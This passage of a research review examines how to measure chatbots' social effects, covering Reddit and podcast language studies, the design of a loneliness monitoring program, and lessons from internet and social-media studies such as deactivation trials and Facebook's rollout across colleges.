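The number of posts could also have held steady if AI-written posts replaced those of people who left. Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-detection software on 274,411 posts and estimated that the AI-written share had grown by 2 to 3 points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. They calculated that this difference would have had to be 5.1 points to hide an 8.3% fall, the smallest anyone had previously reported for Reddit advice communities.

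This evidence covers only questions to strangers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a bug instead of asking on Stack Overflow loses less social contact than someone who stops asking the colleague at the next desk, but no website records the questions people ask their colleagues in person.

### Emotional posts and borrowed words

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, using a language model to label their topics. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to increase in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Of the roughly 4,300 users who wrote about either topic, only 446 wrote about both.

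The rise over the following year is convincing, but its exact start date is less so. Dai and colleagues allowed the trend to change only on the dates of 12 major releases, so a rise that began in April or June would probably have been assigned to GPT-4o's release date too. ChatGPT also gained memory of past conversations around the same time.

Posts show what people find worth writing about, which may differ from what they do. Over the three years, posts about programming became rarer on the forum, and Dai and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT for such tasks had become too ordinary to mention. If emotional use became equally ordinary, posts about it could become rarer while the use kept growing.

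Unscripted speech shows chatbots' influence more clearly than writing does, because nobody can paste ChatGPT's text into a conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after. They tracked 20 words that AI models overuse, including "delve", "surpass" and "boast". Overall use of these words rose by about 23%, while use of 87 synonyms, such as "explore", rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

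The synonyms serve as an outcome that shouldn't change, so a general shift toward formal speech is a poor explanation. A change in topic is a better explanation, since "align" rose from 19 to 26 uses per million words and people who discuss AI on podcasts often talk about aligning it. Anderson and colleagues don't draw a conclusion about the cause.

The much larger podcast study mentioned under spillovers, *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, gets closer to a cause. For each word, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release. Three further results support the link with ChatGPT:

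- The increase was largest for the words ChatGPT favors most, and shrank steadily as the researchers included words it favors less.
- When they pretended that ChatGPT had come out in one of 28 earlier months, they found no increase.
- In an experiment with 496 people, a chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". When people later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

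Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the comparison in the same podcasts, perhaps because newer models use it less or because people had learned to recognize it as a sign of AI. A researcher who measured only in 2021 and 2025 would have missed the rise. Effects on social habits could also come and go as the models change, which is a reason to measure them more often than every few years.

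### Rules for a monitoring program

The word study had an unusually distinctive signal. Loneliness has no such signal, so a program that monitors it needs stricter rules, which it should publish before the data arrive. The rules should specify a few indicators, the exact survey questions, the size of change that would trigger a response, and what that response would be. For example, a statistics agency might promise to investigate if average loneliness is at least 0.05 SD above the projected trend in two consecutive yearly surveys. To track small favors, it could use the question proposed earlier about requests for help.

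The program should also compare regions where chatbot use has grown by different amounts. If chatbots cause loneliness, it should rise most where their use has grown most. Suppose use grows by 30 percentage points in one group of regions and by 10 in another, and each new user becomes 0.10 SD lonelier. Average loneliness then rises by 0.03 SD in the first group and 0.01 SD in the second. Detecting that 0.02 SD gap would take about 78,000 people per group in each survey. Few surveys are that large, but the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, an American telephone survey, interviews more than 400,000 adults a year.

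Comparing age groups may be less useful. Rainie and Anderson report that chatbot use has grown in every demographic group, which leaves less difference in use between groups. Young people's socializing was also already following a different trend. Pandey reports that Americans aged 15 to 24 have gone from socializing for an hour a day to 35 minutes over the past 20 years. Comparing regions has similar problems. Places that took up chatbots early probably have more remote workers, so researchers would need to compare regions that had similar trends before 2022.

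Each survey should also include a negative-control outcome, one that chatbots could not have changed, to detect the effects of a new survey method or greater openness about feelings. For example, it could ask people over 40 whether they were often lonely as children. If the share who say yes rises as much as current loneliness does, people have probably become more willing to report loneliness. This check is imperfect because unhappy people may remember their childhoods as unhappier than they were.

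The last rule is to limit false alarms. A program that tests 10 indicators every quarter at the 5% level runs 40 tests a year, so it will average two false alarms a year even if nothing is changing. Dividing the 5% among the 40 tests solves this, but each survey would then need about 27,000 people instead of 13,000 to find the rise in the earlier example. Testing two indicators once a year would need only about 16,000, which is a strong argument for a short list of indicators.

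A program that runs for decades also has to limit its total risk of false alarms. It could allow a 2.5% risk in the first year, 1.25% in the second, and half the previous year's risk each year after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Dai and colleagues use a more flexible method based on the same principle, which lets them check new posts every day. They calculate that it would have flagged the growth in emotional posts by October 2024, about six months before the flattering GPT-4o update brought the subject to wide attention. But they designed the system after the fact, knowing roughly what it ought to find, so it still needs to be tested on a change that nobody anticipated.

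## What research on social media teaches about these methods

Researchers have studied the social effects of the internet since the mid-1990s and of social media since the mid-2000s. They have surveyed people, followed the same people over time, paid people to stop using a product for a while, and compared groups that got access to it at different times. Often they have used several of these methods on the same product, so we can see which findings held up and how much the results differed between methods.

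### A harm that faded

In 1995 and 1996, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, and used software to record how much each person went online. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet paradox*, followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more became lonelier and more depressed, and talked less with their families. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet mostly to communicate.

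The team surveyed the families again in February 1998. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) gives an early account of the results, which are best known from a later journal article, *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002). Among 208 people, heavier use was no longer associated with increases in loneliness and was now associated with decreases in depression. Of the original links to harm, only the one with stress remained.

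People may have learned to use the internet better. Or the internet may have become more useful, since the number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, and many of the families' friends were now online. Kiesler and colleagues point out that following the same people can't separate these explanations, because the users gained experience while the internet was changing.

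The early estimate of harm may also have been too high. Both analyses adjusted for only one earlier loneliness score, as the simple lagged model does, and that model often produces effects that don't exist. But a lasting trait such as shyness should have produced the same false effect in both periods, so it doesn't easily explain why the result changed.

Chatbot researchers could separate the effects of experience from those of product changes by recruiting new users every year. Comparing first-year users in 2024 with first-year users in 2026 would mainly show the effect of product changes. Comparing first-year and third-year users in 2026 would mainly show the effect of experience. Both comparisons are imperfect because people who start using chatbots late differ from those who start early.

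The Pittsburgh team also tried a randomized experiment. In 1998, they recruited 446 people in households that had just bought a computer or a television, and offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers. Within six months, 94% of the households with the offer were online, but so were 84% of the others. If the internet had made its users 0.10 standard deviations (SD) lonelier, the two groups would have differed by only 0.01 SD, and detecting that would have taken about 157,000 people in each group. The researchers gave up on the comparison and analyzed everyone together.

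A trial that offers people free chatbot subscriptions could fail in the same way. The earlier example assumed the offer would lead 30 more people in every 100 to use a chatbot, three times the difference the Pittsburgh team achieved.

In the combined analysis, people who used the internet more saw friends and family in person slightly more and became slightly more trusting. These were again correlations. Heavier use was also associated with less loneliness among outgoing people but more among introverts, a pattern the researchers called "rich get richer". A chatbot study that reported only the average could miss the same pattern, or its opposite.

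### Six hundred million ways to analyze a survey

The longest dispute about social media is over whether it harms teenagers' mental health. The psychologist Jean Twenge used large American surveys to argue that smartphones and social media had done so, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt later made the same argument. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski responded using a method called specification curve analysis. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of Orben's doctoral thesis, describes the work in detail.

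The method starts from the fact that researchers can defend many ways of analyzing the same survey. One of Orben's three datasets, an American survey of high school students, had five yes-or-no measures of mental health. Researchers could use any one of them or any combination, which gives 31 options. They could measure technology use by television, by electronic devices or by the average of the two (3 options), include control variables or leave them out (2), and either average the mental health answers or count anyone who said yes at least once (2). That makes

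31 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 372 analyses

Orben ran all 372 analyses, sorted the results from most negative to most positive, and plotted them as a curve, with the choices behind each result marked underneath. A second American survey could be analyzed in 40,966 ways and a British one in about 604 million, so for the British survey she ran a selection of 20,004.

Across the three surveys, which covered 355,358 teenagers, well-being was a median of 0.005 to 0.035 SD lower for each additional SD of technology use. Orben created 500 artificial versions of each dataset in which technology use and well-being were unrelated, and none produced a median as large as the real one. The link was therefore unlikely to be chance, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In the British data, wearing glasses had a stronger negative link with well-being (−0.061) than technology use did (−0.042).

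The curve also shows how an earlier analysis compares with other possible ones. In one American survey, the combination of questions that Twenge and colleagues used for social media gave a more negative result than about 88% of the alternatives. For reading news online, their combination gave a result near the middle.

Critics then ran the same method on the same data, but separated social media from television and girls from boys, and dropped control variables that social media might itself affect. For girls, the median link between social media use and mental health was between −0.11 and −0.24. The two curves differed because the researchers were asking different questions, not because either group had miscalculated.

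The critics were right to separate social media from television, because the disputed claim was about social media. We can learn little about Instagram from an average over all screen time, or about companion chatbots from an average over all AI use. Perlis and colleagues' estimates of the effect of AI on depression have this weakness.

The choice of control variables is harder to settle. In the British survey, adding controls reduced the median link from −0.068 to −0.005. Orben's controls included how close teenagers were to their parents and how they felt about school. Like the number of friends in the Character.AI survey, these could be causes or effects of heavy use. A specification curve shows how such choices affect the result, but it can't show which choice is right.

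In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) also objected to a related paper by Orben and Przybylski. They argued that a correlation assumes a straight-line relationship, while in the data twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed.

Heavy social media users can have twice the depression rate of other people even when the correlation between use and depression is tiny. Suppose 5% of teenagers are heavy users and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use explains only about 0.5% of the variation in depression, because most depressed teenagers aren't heavy users. Researchers should therefore report the rates among heavy and light users as well as the correlation.

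Panel studies have narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Social media’s enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) compared British teenagers' social media use and life satisfaction with their own usual levels. It described the effects as "small at best", running in both directions and dependent on the method. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (2026) followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne with yearly surveys. Using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 more people in every 100 having high depressive symptoms a year later (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The paper calls this a small increase. Many parents would disagree if social media caused it, but participants reported their own use, and the analysis adjusted only for measured confounders.

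Fewer studies cover adults. *Lonely individuals show distinct patterns of social media engagement* (Wang, Aledavood and Kulshrestha, 2025) combined six months of phone and computer logs with monthly loneliness surveys. More time on social media was associated with more loneliness, but time spent on games, news, shopping and other activities wasn't. The link was significant among middle-aged phone users and computer users over 60, but not among people aged 18 to 30. The same design would work for chatbots, with ChatGPT and Replika as separate categories, but it wouldn't show whether chatbots make people lonelier or lonely people use them more.

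Anyone who publishes a survey or panel study of chatbots could include a specification curve with little extra work. A study with two loneliness measures, three measures of chatbot use, two statistical models and two sets of controls would need only 24 analyses. Readers would most want to see these analyses in studies like Folk and Dunn's panel, where one measure of isolation gave a significant result and the other didn't.

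### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the platform for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Later deactivation experiments imitated this trial. Those who left spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, and many kept using Facebook less after the trial.

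A much larger trial followed before the 2020 election, as part of Meta's collaboration with outside academics. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest, who served as the comparison group, $25 to stay off for one week. Zhao and colleagues borrowed this design, giving their own comparison group a one-day break from AI.

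Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this effect was no longer significant after a correction for the study's 61 outcomes. The average effect on each question was as if about 4 people in 100 had answered that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

Among women aged 18 to 24, the improvement from leaving Instagram was 0.111 SD, nearly three times the average. This fits the worry about Instagram's effect on young women, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the differences between the four age and gender groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062). People over 35 benefited more from leaving Facebook than younger people did, which hardly anyone had predicted.

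The larger trial also corrected the first one on how people spent the time they saved. In 2018, researchers had asked participants about this, but in 2020 more than a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but used their phones for only 9 fewer, because they moved to other apps. Those who left Instagram didn't significantly reduce their total phone time. Zhao and colleagues' finding that people socialized more without AI relies on participants' own reports, so the next trial would benefit from phone records.

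Participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about 1 in 530 ended up in the main analysis. Weighting made the sample resemble other users in politics, education and platform use, but it couldn't correct for whatever made participants willing to leave Facebook.

The results for the two platforms can't be compared directly with the AI trial's, because the 2020 study included no question about loneliness. Zhao and colleagues found less loneliness and no change in mood, but a trial of their size would usually miss a mood change as small as 0.06 SD.

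### Whole campuses and collective traps

Paying individuals to leave Facebook doesn't show the effect of a whole community getting it. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied that effect by using Facebook's gradual spread across colleges. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges at different times over the next two and a half years, so they could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations on average across all students, including any who never joined. The researchers traced much of the harm to students comparing themselves unfavorably with others.

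Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the estimate describes a product that no longer exists. It is also an average over students who had known each other before Facebook arrived, unlike students who start college today.

Haidt has argued in his newsletter After Babel that social media traps its users, because a girl who quits Instagram alone might be worse off even if all girls would gain from everyone quitting. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

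For TikTok, the difference between the two situations is $87, which is roughly what the average student would pay to avoid being the only one left out. Taken alone, the $59 would suggest that TikTok makes students better off. The result is based on students' expectations, though, and nobody observed a campus where everyone had left TikTok.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked AI users how much money they would accept to give it up for a month, and half would have done so for about $11. Nobody appears to have asked how much users would accept if the people around them gave it up too. A student who uses ChatGPT mainly because her classmates do might accept less if the whole class stopped, or even pay for that to happen.

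### What the designs agree on

The table puts the main results side by side.

| Design | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of new internet users | Kiesler and colleagues | More loneliness with heavier use at first, no link later |
| Surveys of teenagers, all defensible analyses | *Improving Transparency* | Well-being 0.005 to 0.035 SD lower for each 1 SD more technology use |
| Four weeks off Facebook | Allcott and colleagues, 2018 trial | Well-being about 0.09 SD higher |
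| Six weeks off Facebook or Instagram | Allcott and colleagues, 2020 trial | Emotional state 0.060 or 0.041 SD better |
| Facebook's arrival at colleges | Braghieri and colleagues | Mental health about 0.085 SD worse |

Apart from the later internet results, the estimates agree in direction. Makarin told a reporter in 2023 that the picture was becoming "more and more consistent", according to WNYC's *The truth about teens, social media and the mental health crisis*. The estimates are also closer in size than the debate about them suggests. The survey figures are for a 1 SD difference in use, whereas the trials compare use with almost none. If quitting reduces use by 1.5 SD, a survey slope of 0.035 implies an effect of about 0.05 SD, between the 2020 Instagram and Facebook results.

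However, that agreement may be luck. In the 2020 trial, ordinary survey methods gave different results from the experiment for the same participants, and the differences went in unpredictable directions. A correlation between chatbot use and loneliness could therefore be too high or too low, and no standard correction would fix it.

People still disagree about what an effect of 0.05 SD means for a country. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) presents seven lines of evidence that the harm is large enough to change national figures. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of people that age by about 17% of that amount. But the researchers warn against treating the 17% as Instagram's share of the rise. Spending five extra weeks off an app while one's friends stay on it could have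 a much smaller effect than growing up without it, or a larger one if the relief wears off.

An average effect can also be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned teenagers several times a day for a week and estimated the effect separately for each teenager. According to *Dynamics of adolescents’ smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral*, 46% felt better after scrolling through social media, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. If the 46% each gained 0.10 SD and the 10% each lost 0.46 SD, the average effect would be zero.

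Each teenager answered for only a week, so some of these differences must be due to chance, and a teenager who feels worse after an hour on Instagram may not be harmed by it over a year. Chatbot researchers could use the same approach over several months. Because a chatbot adapts to each user, its effects may vary between people even more than those of a shared feed.

### Evidence that comes too late

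Facebook reached its first colleges in 2004, and the best study of its arrival there came out in 2022. The larger deactivation trial took place in the autumn of 2020, but its results on emotional state appeared in April 2025, after Meta had reduced the political content in people's feeds. Orben and J. Nathan Matias (2025) argue in *Science* that this delay results from the way researchers study technology, because companies change their products faster than outside researchers can get data and funding. They propose gathering reports of harm early and letting governments act on less evidence than governments usually demand.

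The Pittsburgh study illustrates a risk of that proposal, since a government that had acted on the 1998 results might have discouraged home internet access just as the harm was fading. Acting early makes most sense for measures that cost little and are easy to reverse, such as requiring companies to keep old versions of a model for researchers.

Australia is testing a much more drastic measure. Since December 10, 2025, it has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. By mid-January 2026, according to the government, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Only around 2 million Australians are aged 10 to 15, so many of these must have been second accounts or unused ones. The total is evidence that companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers stopped using the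 platforms, because a teenager who lost two accounts and opened a third would still add two to the count.

Australia's online safety regulator is evaluating the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s in a study that involves Stanford University's Social Media Lab and follows young people and their parents over time. The ban should reveal more than any deactivation trial about collective traps, in which people stay on a platform because their peers do, since a whole class loses its accounts together. Researchers could compare Australians just under and just over 16, but the older group also loses contact with younger friends and siblings, so this comparison would miss part of the effect. New Zealand teenagers would be a useful second comparison.

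If 14-year-olds who lost Instagram under the ban began talking to ChatGPT or Character.AI in the evenings, the ban's effects would combine those of less social media and more chatbot use. An evaluation that didn't measure chatbot use could mistake its effects for those of using less social media.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

Conversations with chatbots are private. Much of the harm that Braghieri and colleagues found came from seeing how other students presented their lives, which ChatGPT doesn't show its users. Their estimate of 0.085 SD for Facebook therefore can't be used to predict the size of a chatbot's effect, even if their study design is worth copying. Because chatbot conversations are private, researchers also lack the public posts that have been a main source of data on social media.

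Unlike Facebook, a chatbot is useful even if none of your friends use it. This difference affects both natural experiments and trials. Facebook spread campus by campus, which made it easy to compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't, but people take up chatbots individually. In a trial, someone who leaves Instagram may miss invitations from friends who are still there, so the trial measures the benefit of leaving minus the harm of being left out. Someone who gives up ChatGPT doesn't lose contact with friends, so a trial in which individuals stop using it may come closer to measuring the effect of everyone stopping. It would still miss the effect of friends calling participants less because they ask chatbots instead.

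People also use general-purpose assistants mainly for tasks. In the AI deactivation trial, relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected, and 20% of participants said they had never used AI socially. People who leave Facebook can fill the time with TikTok, but people who leave ChatGPT still have to write the letter or fix the spreadsheet, and may ask someone to help. Social media research usually counts minutes, which would not capture these requests for help. Companion chatbots are more like social media because people use them to pass time and feel close to someone, though in this case to a chatbot rather than a person.

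People used the early internet for many purposes, which makes it seem a better match for general-purpose assistants, but they used it mainly for email. The harm in Pittsburgh probably faded partly because more of the families' friends came online and could write back. ChatGPT doesn't become a better way to reach friends when they start using it too, so if it does reduce contact between people, wider use alone is no reason to expect that harm to fade.
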